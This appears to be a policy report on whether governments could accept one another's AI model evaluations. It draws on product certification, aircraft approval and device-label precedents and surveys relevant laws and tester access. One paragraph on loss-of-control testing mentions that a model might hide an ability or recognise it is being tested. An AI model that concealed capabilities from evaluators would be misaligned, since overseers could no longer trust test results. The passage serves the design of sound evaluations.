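| EAL1 | Whether the product works as its documents describe |
| EAL2 | The basic design, the developer's own tests, and obvious weaknesses |
| EAL3 | More of the design, more tests, and security where the product is developed |
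| EAL4 | The detailed design and some of the source code |
| EAL5 to EAL7 | Increasingly rigorous descriptions of the design, ending in mathematical proof |

A product with a higher level is not necessarily more secure, because developers can write their own list of security claims. A firewall with modest claims might reach EAL4, while a better one with ambitious claims reaches only EAL2.

The original arrangement, from 2000, recognised certificates up to EAL4. Members replaced it on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. Recognition now stops at EAL2 unless the product meets a "collaborative protection profile", in which case it can extend to EAL4. International groups of specialists write these profiles, each of which sets out shared requirements and test activities for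 one type of product, such as network equipment or disk encryption.

Suppose Germany certifies a firewall at EAL4 against the developer's own list of claims. Under the rule in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, Japan should treat the certificate as EAL2, even though the German evaluator also read some of the source code. Members stopped recognising some deeper work because they wanted evaluations that different laboratories could repeat and compare, which is easier when laboratories have to run the same tests on the same type of product.

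The arrangement also allows a member government to refuse a certificate if recognising it would conflict with national law, particularly if the product would protect classified information. A foreign certificate might therefore help a company sell encryption software to a tax office but not to an intelligence agency.

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) has some members that issue certificates and others that only accept them, according to Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA*. Before a country can issue certificates, experts from other members follow some of its evaluations from start to finish. Members also reassess one another's schemes periodically. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that the arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, when Cyprus joined. More countries were due to sign in Rome in September 2026, according to ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition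 Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony*.

China is not a member, though its national standard, GB/T 18336, is based on the same international standard that members use. Sharing a standard has not been enough for recognition, which would also require other governments to trust Chinese laboratories and the authority that supervises them. In 2008 China announced compulsory certification for 13 types of security product. Foreign governments objected that companies might have to reveal their source code, and China later limited the rule to government purchasing.

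Chinese companies can still get certificates from members of the arrangement. In 2020 Spain certified a 5G base station made by Huawei. The same year, Britain told its phone companies to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The British government was worried partly about American sanctions on Huawei's supply of chips, and no test of a base station could have addressed that worry. A government that distrusts a Chinese AI developer might likewise reject the developer's model even if it accepts every test result.

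Certified products can also have serious flaws. In 2017 researchers found that software on widely used chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer, generated encryption keys that attackers could break. The chips had been certified above EAL4. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. The evaluators had examined the product closely but missed the flaw, and governments that relied on their work had no chance to find it themselves.

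Some governments have also decided that running a scheme isn't worth the effort. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that British demand was low and that evaluating single products was becoming less relevant. It argued that security also depends on how an organisation designs its whole system and how quickly it responds to threats. New Zealand did the same in 2021. Both countries still accept foreign certificates, so a government can benefit from the arrangement without testing anything itself.

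Under the 2014 change, members recognised less by default and more where they had agreed on detailed tests, instead of waiting to agree on everything. AI institutes could take the same approach, since their joint exercises suggest that they can reproduce simple tests more reliably than complicated ones.

A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version and configuration of a product. Since 2019, certificates have moved to an archive after five years unless the issuing authority extends them. This works reasonably well for smart cards, which may change little in that time, but AI services change far more often. Common Criteria has a similar problem with cloud software, which providers also update often. Its specialists published their first guidance for cloud evaluations only in February 2024 and revised it a year later.

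### Aircraft

Aviation authorities rely on one another's design checks as well as test data. When Boeing designs an aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States checks the design and issues a type certificate. Foreign authorities then validate that certificate, usually by examining selected parts of the design and relying on the FAA for the rest. For Airbus aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies the design and the FAA validates the certificate. Each authority still issues its own approval and can ground an aircraft in its own territory.

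In a 2011 agreement, the EU and the United States set out how far each would rely on the other in approving aircraft. Patrick Ky, then EASA's head, told the European Parliament that the agreement had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA had approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). This saved both agencies work but gave EASA fewer chances to notice any FAA mistakes.

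Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX* (2021) explains that MCAS took its data from a single sensor. When that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

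Investigators criticised the FAA's oversight, including its reliance on Boeing employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. When EASA relied on the FAA, it therefore also relied partly on Boeing. The same could happen with AI if an institute used a developer's own tests in its report and a foreign government then relied on the report.

Other regulators stopped deferring to the FAA within days of the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA, which had certified the design and knew it best, did not ground the aircraft until 13 March.

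EASA then set four conditions for letting the aircraft fly again. According to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* and Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021), these were:

- Investigators understood the two accidents well enough.
- EASA had approved Boeing's design changes and made them compulsory.
- EASA had completed its own wider review of the design.
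- Pilots had received proper training.

The third condition annoyed Boeing and some American officials because EASA insisted on reviewing all the aircraft's critical systems, not just MCAS. EASA also carried out its own flight tests and simulator sessions, and Ky said that it "did not rely on others to do this for us".

EASA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. EASA's *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* describes new software, rewiring, revised manuals, pilot training and a test flight for each aircraft before it carried passengers again. Authorities in Brazil and Canada had already given their own conditional approvals, according to Mining Weekly's *Boeing 737 MAX cleared to return to service by European aviation regulators*. China's authority did not clear the aircraft until December 2021.

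EASA required the same physical changes as the FAA, but the two agencies differed on some procedures. For example, EASA allowed pilots to disconnect the device that shakes the controls to warn of a stall if the warning was false, and the FAA did not.

EASA's review was useful even though it agreed with the FAA. EASA could not have known beforehand that it would agree, and after the crashes many passengers had little reason to trust the FAA's judgement alone. The review also gave EASA leverage over Boeing, which promised, at EASA's insistence, to make further safety improvements after the aircraft returned to service.

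The FAA and EASA kept their agreement. In a 2026 report for Reuters, Shepardson wrote that the crashes had damaged relations and led EASA to look more closely at Boeing's designs. By then, officials from both agencies said relations were much better, and the agencies were working on an agreement to share data about certification and risk. EASA was able to rely less on the FAA while still cooperating with it only because it had kept its own engineers and test pilots who could examine an aircraft. An AI institute that accepts foreign results will need to keep some testers for the same reason.

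Aviation authorities agree that a crash is a failure, and investigators publish detailed reports on crashes, so authorities can find out whether their trust in each other was justified. AI bodies do not agree on a list of hazards, as their differences over bias and political content show. Some harms from AI would also be hard to trace to a bad test. If a model helped a criminal write malicious software, the victim might never learn which model was used or which institute had tested it.

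### Cybersecurity labels for smart devices

A cheap home camera can let a stranger watch a family if every unit leaves the factory with the same password. Singapore introduced a label in 2020 to show how well such devices are protected. It has four levels, which Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany* (2024) describes:

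1. The device meets three basic requirements, such as having a unique default password and receiving software updates.
2. It meets all the mandatory requirements of a European standard for consumer devices, ETSI EN 303 645.
3. The developer considered security throughout the design, and an approved laboratory has examined the software.
4. An approved laboratory has also tried to break into the device.

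The label is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers, which need at least Level 1. By October 2025 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore had labelled more than 800 products, according to its *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025).

Singapore has made separate arrangements with several countries. Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* explains how each foreign scheme corresponds to its own levels:

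| Partner | Foreign label or rule | Matching level in Singapore | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Cybersecurity Label | 3 | 2021 to August 2025 |
| Germany | IT Security Label | 2 | Since 2022 |
| Korea | Certification of IoT Cybersecurity, Basic level or above | 3 | Since January 2025 |
| UK | Compliance with the product security law | 1, after a simplified application | Signed in 2025 |
| Japan | JC-STAR, first level | 1, after a simplified application | Since June 2026 |

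Each country keeps its own scheme and decides whether labels are compulsory. The arrangements also list the products they cover, such as cameras, televisions, toys and lights. Because the agreements are bilateral, recognition under one does not always carry over to another. A German manufacturer of smart lamps can use its German label to show that its lamps meet Level 2 in Singapore, but it cannot then use that Singaporean status in Korea, which recognises only Level 3 and above.

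Singapore's arrangement with Japan shows that two governments can partly recognise each other's labels even when their requirements differ. A product with a Singaporean label must provide extra evidence on nine Japanese requirements to get the Japanese label. In the other direction, most products need extra evidence on only one Singaporean requirement, and routers need it on five more. Manufacturers therefore avoid a full reassessment, and the two countries do not have to treat their labels as equivalent.

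Partners in these labelling agreements check one another less closely than under MAD. Singapore's published account describes matching levels and supplementary evidence, but does not mention regular foreign inspections of each scheme. Laboratories test products at Singapore's two higher levels and at every Korean level, while the German label relies mainly on a manufacturer's declaration, which the German agency can check later. Such light checks seem reasonable for a smart lamp, but not for an AI model that can break into company networks.

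The arrangement with Finland ended on 1 August 2025 because Finland closed its labelling scheme. Neither country had accused the other of poor testing. Manufacturers that had got both labels through a single application lost one of them. AI institutes are young and ministers can change their remits, so an agreement between two of them could end just as suddenly.

Governments could copy the narrow scope of these arrangements and their practice of asking only for missing evidence. If a British report covered chemical and biological risks, for example, an EU authority that accepted it would need further evidence only on radiological and nuclear ones. Labels are easier to recognise than AI tests, however, because most of the basic requirements have plain answers. Inspectors in Helsinki and Singapore would agree on whether a camera has a unique default password. An AI model's score depends much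 more on how the tester runs the test.

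## What AI laws and standards allow today

Two governments that wanted to accept each other's AI tests would have to work within existing laws. The EU's AI Act has a clause for foreign assessors, but it applies only to certain AI products, not to the general-purpose models that the institutes test. AI laws elsewhere contain little about assessments made abroad, and the best-known international certificate for AI covers how a company is run rather than what its models do.

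### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system can be "high-risk" because it has a use that the act lists, such as recruitment, lending, education or policing, or because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must then meet requirements on data, accuracy, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, and show through a conformity assessment that it has done so.

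For most of the listed uses, providers carry out this assessment themselves. A Canadian company can check its recruitment tool in Toronto and declare that it meets the European rules, so the EU has no foreign certificate to accept or refuse.

Providers need an outside assessor, called a notified body, in two main cases. The first is when a product's own safety law requires one. The second is when the provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, has not fully applied the official European standards. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents, and can run its own tests.

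Under *Article 39* of the EU AI Act, an assessor outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with its country. The assessor must also meet the requirements for European notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". These requirements include independence from the provider, confidentiality, and staff who understand the type of AI they assess. Under Recital 127, the European Commission should "actively explore" ways of recognising foreign assessments, and in particular pursue mutual recognition agreements.

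This is traditional recognition, in which a foreign laboratory tests against the importer's rules. A Japanese laboratory could certify a face recognition system for sale in Europe without Japan adopting anything like the AI Act, but a certificate showing that the system met Japanese rules would not be enough.

Article 39 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*, but the EU does not appear to have concluded any agreement under it. Switzerland is an obvious candidate for one. MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) reports that the two sides signed an update to their recognition agreement on 2 March 2026, with rules for twenty product sectors. Under the Council of the EU's text, each side accepts reports and certificates from the other's recognised bodies. However, a Swiss body assessing an AI-based medical scanner could do the AI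 part of the work only if the agreement covered the AI Act's requirements as well as those for medical devices.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation leaves Article 39 as it was but changes much of the system around it.

The largest change is that the requirements for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that oversee assessment. Even if the EU signed an agreement under Article 39 now, foreign assessors would have little compulsory work for at least a year.

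The Omnibus also makes it easier for European assessors to qualify. Where the product law allows it, a body can apply once to work under both that law and the AI Act. Under certain conditions, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The AI rules for those products start more than six months after that deadline, so most of these bodies will probably need the new designation before much of the work arrives.

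A new annex lists codes for types of product, biometric system and underlying technology. Authorities will use these codes to record what each body is competent to assess, much as accreditation covers a stated list of tests. An agreement with another country could use the same codes to specify what its laboratories may assess for the European market. A Korean laboratory, for example, could be allowed to assess face recognition but not surgical robots.

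Other changes leave less work for outside assessors. Machinery moves to separate rules. A product's need for an outside assessment no longer brings its AI under the high-risk rules if the assessment is needed only for something like radio interference. The EU also confirmed that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to choose an outside assessment, if the law for that product allows an alternative.

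The Omnibus puts the AI Office in charge of some AI systems, including many that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Office is responsible for the assessment and must give the work to a notified body "designated in accordance with this Regulation". It is unclear whether a foreign body working under Article 39 would count as designated. This affects few systems for now, mainly biometric ones, because the Office's remit excludes most AI in regulated products.

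### General-purpose models and external evaluators

Article 39 does not cover tests of general-purpose models, because notified bodies do not assess those models or issue certificates for them. If the EU and Britain signed an agreement under Article 39, a British laboratory could certify a face recognition system for sale in Paris, but the AI Security Institute's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra would have no status under it.

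Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office can demand information and run its own evaluations, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. A developer can use the Code of Practice to show that it complies. But the European Union notes in the Omnibus that following such a code does not give a developer a "presumption of conformity", which would require authorities to treat the developer as compliant unless they had evidence otherwise.

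The Code requires a signatory to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The signatory can skip this step if it shows that the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its assessment.

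To qualify, an evaluator needs three things:

1. expertise in the risk and experience of testing models;
2. adequate information security;
3. an agreement to protect any commercial secrets it sees.

None of these depends on nationality, and the Code does not require accreditation or an agreement with the evaluator's country. The British institute seems to qualify to test for cyberattack risks, since it has specialist staff and already handles unreleased models under agreements with developers. A private foreign evaluator could qualify too. So foreign tests of the models that Article 39 leaves out can already be used in European supervision without a treaty.

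The American institute is a harder case because, although it has the expertise, its mandate includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The AI Office could reasonably ask whether the institute is independent enough to judge an American developer's model for a European regulator. It could ask a similar question about any government that tested a national champion's model.

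Suppose an American developer asks the British institute to test a new model for cyberattack risks. The developer must explain why it chose the institute in the report that the Code requires for each model, and include any available report from the institute, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office may find this convincing, ask for more, or run its own test. It has not promised to accept the institute's result, nor has the institute promised to test every model that needs an evaluator. The developer would also need another evaluator, or more work from the institute, for risks not yet covered, such as nuclear and radiological ones.

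This arrangement also gives the developer considerable influence, because a company can choose an institute known for quick tests over one known for demanding tests. A formal agreement between public authorities could prevent this by naming the bodies whose work is accepted, or by letting the AI Office choose among them.

### Laws in the United States, Korea and China

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could cite a British or Japanese test in these documents without California approving the test, but the test would not release the company from any duty.

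California has one provision that resembles a finding of equivalence. The state's emergency services office can designate a federal rule on reporting serious incidents if the rule is at least as strict as California's. Developers can then follow the federal rule instead. The provision covers incident reports, not tests, and does not extend to foreign rules.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on published frameworks and incident reports, so New York will have no certificates to recognise. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor might well use a foreign institute's findings as evidence, but auditing a developer is different from testing one model. If other jurisdictions also require audits, companies will presumably want one audit to satisfy them all, and Illinois would then have to decide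 which jurisdictions' auditors to accept.

Korea's AI Basic Act encourages companies with "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care and energy, to seek verification or certification, but does not require it. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative there. The authorities can question this representative about a foreign test, but the appointment does not commit them to accepting the test.

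China's registration rules leave less room for accepting foreign test results. A provider has to meet Chinese content requirements, and a foreign laboratory's finding that a model cannot help with a cyberattack does not show that the model meets them. The 2024 guidance also instructed companies that built a service on somebody else's model to use one already registered with the Chinese authorities. A foreign report on an unregistered model would not have met that condition.

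| Law | Who assesses | Standing of a foreign assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk systems | The provider, or a notified body for biometric systems and some products | A foreign body can replace a notified body only under an agreement |
| EU: general-purpose models | The developer, external evaluators and the AI Office | Usable as evidence under the Code, but the Office need not accept it |
| California and New York | The developer, with third parties if it chooses | The developer can cite it, with no special legal effect |
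| Illinois | The developer, with an independent auditor from 2028 | An auditor might use it as evidence |
| Korea | The company, with voluntary certification | No general recognition clause |
| China | The provider or an outside tester | Does not replace the Chinese assessment |

Only the EU appears to have a clause that would let a foreign body's certificate substitute for a domestic one. The American states need such a clause less because their laws do not require a company to obtain a certificate before releasing a model.

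### Standards for companies and for products

The best-known certificate in AI is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records and check its own performance. An outside certifier then audits these arrangements.

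A well-organised company can still produce a dangerous model. Suppose two developers both require staff to test whether each new model can carry out cyberattacks, and require a director to approve its release. An auditor finds that both companies follow these rules, and both get certificates. One company's model can take over a simulated network and the other's cannot, but the certificates don't show this difference. The auditor has checked that each company ran the tests and acted on the results according to its own policies, which could allow very different levels of risk.

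Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006 from 2025, requires certifiers to use auditors who understand AI and to allow enough time for the size and complexity of the organisation. An accreditation body can use it to check a certifier, so a customer in Brazil has some reason to trust a certificate issued in Japan. International recognition is therefore most advanced for the certificate that provides the least information about a model. The certificate would still be useful to a foreign authority checking whether a developer kept proper records or had somebody in charge of safety.

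The AI Act needs more specific standards because it requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which leaves much of the judgement to assessors. An assessor in Lyon might accept a face recognition system that wrongly matches one person in a thousand, while one in Seoul might reject it. Harmonised standards should narrow such differences, and companies that follow them get a presumption of conformity, which the Code cannot provide.

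The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for these documents in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. The first major draft, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until October 2025. The drafters could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, because it lets an organisation manage AI according to its own objectives, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must also request standards that help companies meet the AI Act and product laws together. Until standards exist, foreign bodies covered by an Article 39 agreement would have to apply requirements that European bodies have not yet learned to apply consistently.

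### Mappings between frameworks

Governments have also compared their voluntary frameworks. In October 2023 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and NIST published a "crosswalk" that matches each AI Verify process with the corresponding parts of NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Singapore has since mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, and Japan has published a comparison of its business guidelines with NIST's framework.

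For example, a bank in Singapore might have records showing who can override its lending system and how often they do. The mapping shows where those records fit in the American framework, so the bank can reuse them for an American customer, which saves paperwork. The mapping also reveals gaps, much as Singapore and Japan found nine extra requirements when they compared their labels for smart devices.

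But neither government agreed to accept the other's findings. NIST's framework has no pass mark, and two entries that the mapping treats as equivalent can lead to very different tests. Both might include a fairness check, for instance, but one company might compare selection rates while another compares error rates. Mappings also go out of date. For example, the White House ordered changes to NIST's framework that could leave some of Singapore's fairness entries without a clear American counterpart.

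### An assessment of 24 countries

In November 2026, Qiao and colleagues led a report for the World Internet Conference that tried to measure how ready countries are to govern advanced AI. It covers 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones and three poorer ones. They include every country in the Network except Kenya. The researchers looked for public evidence on 130 points, such as whether a country has national AI standards. They used the answers to place each country in a tier on each of 22 indicators, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D.

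One indicator is called "Mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement capacity". Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries, so at most seven, reached one of its top two tiers, which the report describes as having "relatively stable arrangements". Under the scoring rules, reaching these tiers does not necessarily mean that a country recognises foreign AI certificates.

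The indicator combines six points:

- whether the country's accreditation body has joined a worldwide recognition arrangement
- whether the country has signed a regulatory cooperation arrangement that involves AI
- whether it has a way to handle cross-border complaints about AI
- whether it has taken part in joint investigations or similar cooperation
- whether it has issued rulings on foreign AI providers
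- whether it reviews AI services from abroad

A country reaches tier A if it meets the fourth and fifth points and either the third or the sixth. It could reach that tier without recognising any foreign certificates. A country that met only the first point would be in tier D, the lowest. Tier S requires all six, but the first point concerns accreditation in general, so a country could meet it through its arrangements for testing steel or food. The indicator therefore measures cross-border enforcement better than it measures recognition.

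The method has other limits. It penalises countries that publish little, because the researchers counted an answer as "no" if they found no evidence in their chosen sources. It also gives France, Germany and Italy credit for EU laws that apply directly to them. The report gives no overall scores or rankings, and its results do not extend to countries outside the sample. Still, unlike many such indexes, it explains its rules in enough detail for readers to check what a tier means.

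The paper's recommendations are more useful here than its figures. Qiao and colleagues want countries to begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and then to "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". They also suggest looking for links between audits and certificates in different countries. The proposed exchanges and joint evaluations closely resemble what the Network already does, although China is not a member.

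### The Paris Declaration

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is the most direct international promise so far to make AI test results comparable. In it, a group of governments and companies committed on 9 November 2026 to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards, tools and methods. The framework would mainly cover cyberattack, CBRN and loss of control, the harms on which national lists already agree most, and would leave out bias and political content.

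The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools, risk assessments, stress-test results and red-teaming protocols. A standard format would address one of the questions the Network left open in February, provided it included settings such as the number of attempts.

However, limiting the public repository to "non-sensitive" material could exclude much of the best evidence. Institutes already withhold details of their tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are among the declaration's main subjects. The repository might therefore contain much more about how to run tests than about their results.

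Published lists of signatories differ:

| | Dutch government's list | Canadian government's list |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the UK | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | The same nine and Sakana AI |
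| Civil society | None listed | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |

The likely reason is timing, since the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) says the statement was still open to new endorsements. The wording also differs slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

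On the longer list, four of the Network's nine member countries signed: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. Scott (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed as of 10 November. The American government's absence matters particularly because its institute has tested many of the leading models and could have supplied a large share of the results.

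Scott also pointed out that it was unclear how anybody would enforce the commitments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The declaration's text supports both criticisms. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. No government promises to act on another government's results or to stop repeating its tests.

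The declaration refers to safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". A government could use that wording to recognise a standard written abroad, but it would have to do so under its own law.

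## Access to models and trust between governments

The signatories of the Paris Declaration want standard reports on the most advanced models, but an institute can report only on models it can access. To test an unreleased model, it needs the developer's permission or the legal power to require access. A foreign authority that relies on the institute's results depends on that access too.

### What testers need to see

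Most users can only send a model prompts and read its answers. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent evaluations, treats open-ended access of this kind as the minimum and access to the model's internal workings as the ideal (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). Under the standard, evaluators should also have enough time and computing power, and should control their methods and how their results are presented.

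A test before release can change the developer's decision about releasing a model. A later test might still lead the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model, but by then people may have used it to do harm. Adan and colleagues studied twelve evaluation projects in Africa, and none documented access to unreleased models or to the internals of commercial ones.

A model's score can change greatly when testers have access to a version without safeguards. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 cyber tasks, but its safeguards make it refuse 70 per cent of them, whatever their difficulty. An institute testing a copy without safeguards would report 80 per cent, while a foreign authority testing the public version would get about 24 per cent. The first figure estimates what a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could do with the model, and the second estimates what an ordinary user could do. If the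 authority didn't know that the institute had different access, it might wrongly conclude that the institute had exaggerated.

Access to a model's internals matters most when testing for loss of control. A tester who sees only the model's answers cannot easily tell whether it lacks an ability or is hiding it. With access to the internals, they can look for signs that the model has recognised that it is being tested, or retrain a copy to see whether the ability appears. Developers guard this access closely because anyone who copied the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) could run the model.

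Testers also need the right to publish bad results. Suppose an institute tests ten models, finds serious problems in three, and lets each developer veto the report on its own model. If those three developers use their vetoes, a foreign authority will see seven reassuring reports, all of them accurate, and never learn about the other three. Even without a veto, a tester might soften its findings for fear of losing access to the next model.

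### Who can insist on access

The EU has the clearest legal power to access models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act covers models that developers place on the EU market, so the Commission probably could not demand access to a model that a company offered only to a few American organisations.

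The British institute relies on developers' consent to test their models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. The remits of the Japanese, Singaporean and Canadian institutes do not appear to include a power to demand models either.

The American institute also works through voluntary agreements, but its government has other ways to control access. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this essentially banned foreigners from using them. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models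 from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government can therefore keep a model from foreign testers even if it cannot make the developer submit that model for testing.

China's registration rules give its authorities leverage over companies that want to offer certain public services there, but not over models that aren't offered in the Chinese market.

Nobody needs permission to test a model that anyone can download. An institute can run it on its own computers, study its internals and try to remove its safeguards. Institutes in other countries can do the same, so they can check each other's results much more easily than they could for an unreleased model.

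### The American request of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. Eight days later Kelly, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had not let the British institute test the model before release, although similar American organisations had received access. The institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced AI in future.

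On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan adds that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. The American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

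*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. The British institute could presumably still use the public versions, but it would have needed the companies' help to test the models without safeguards.

The administration then changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Reuters could not immediately get a comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

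Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Politico described a request, and its story appeared about two weeks after the news that Anthropic had withheld the model. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, so the government was probably involved from the start, but Anthropic may also have had its own reasons. The reversal is less well sourced than the request, though it is consistent with the Zero Energy results of 1 December 2026, for which the British institute tested two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off.

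The American official told Politico the reason was that the developers are "American companies", and did not criticise the quality of British testing. A third country that had agreed to rely on British results would have had none for Mythos 5.1 before release, however good the institute's methods were. It would have needed either an American report, if the US government chose to share one, or a test of its own, if Anthropic agreed.

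A country that waits for another government's report on a model may also start repairing its software weeks after that government does. A model that can find flaws in software used in the United States can find them in the same software elsewhere, and the government that tests the model first can start repairs first.

The official described the restriction as American policy "with every new frontier model", which suggests it was not an exception, though allies might regard it as one because it seems to have lasted only weeks. The reports of the reversal mention no British right to future access.

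### What institutes share and what they withhold

Even an institute with good access cannot pass on everything it learns. At the Network's first meeting, members promised to share research, the results of domestic evaluations and technical tools "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) suggests how the British and American institutes could decide what is appropriate to share.

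Under Thurnherr's method, an institute should share a kind of information with the whole Network if it contains no company secrets and if leaking it could neither help someone build more capable models nor threaten national security. Otherwise, the institute should withhold the information or share it only with a trusted ally. It should decide unclear cases individually.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the Network |
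|---|---|---|
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Detailed evaluation methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Testing software | Test results, once the model is public | Test results before release |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Early research results | Weights and other company secrets |
| Lessons about running an institute | Risk estimates and forecasts | Reports of cyber incidents at developers |

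Unfortunately, a foreign authority would most want the information in the second and third columns. Standards and software help two institutes test the same way, but they contain no results. If a result arrives only after a model's release, the authority cannot use it to decide whether the model should be released.

The case for withholding early results depends partly on the fact that developers give access voluntarily. If the British institute sent findings on an unreleased model to every Network member and one of them leaked the findings, the developer might refuse to cooperate next time. Thurnherr accepts that good relations with companies may matter less if institutes gain the power to compel cooperation.

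The European Commission has that power for general-purpose models, but it must also protect company secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act allows it to exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" under a confidentiality arrangement. The British institute is not a regulator, so it might not qualify. American drug inspectors had a similar problem until the 2012 law allowed them to share certain trade secrets with foreign governments.

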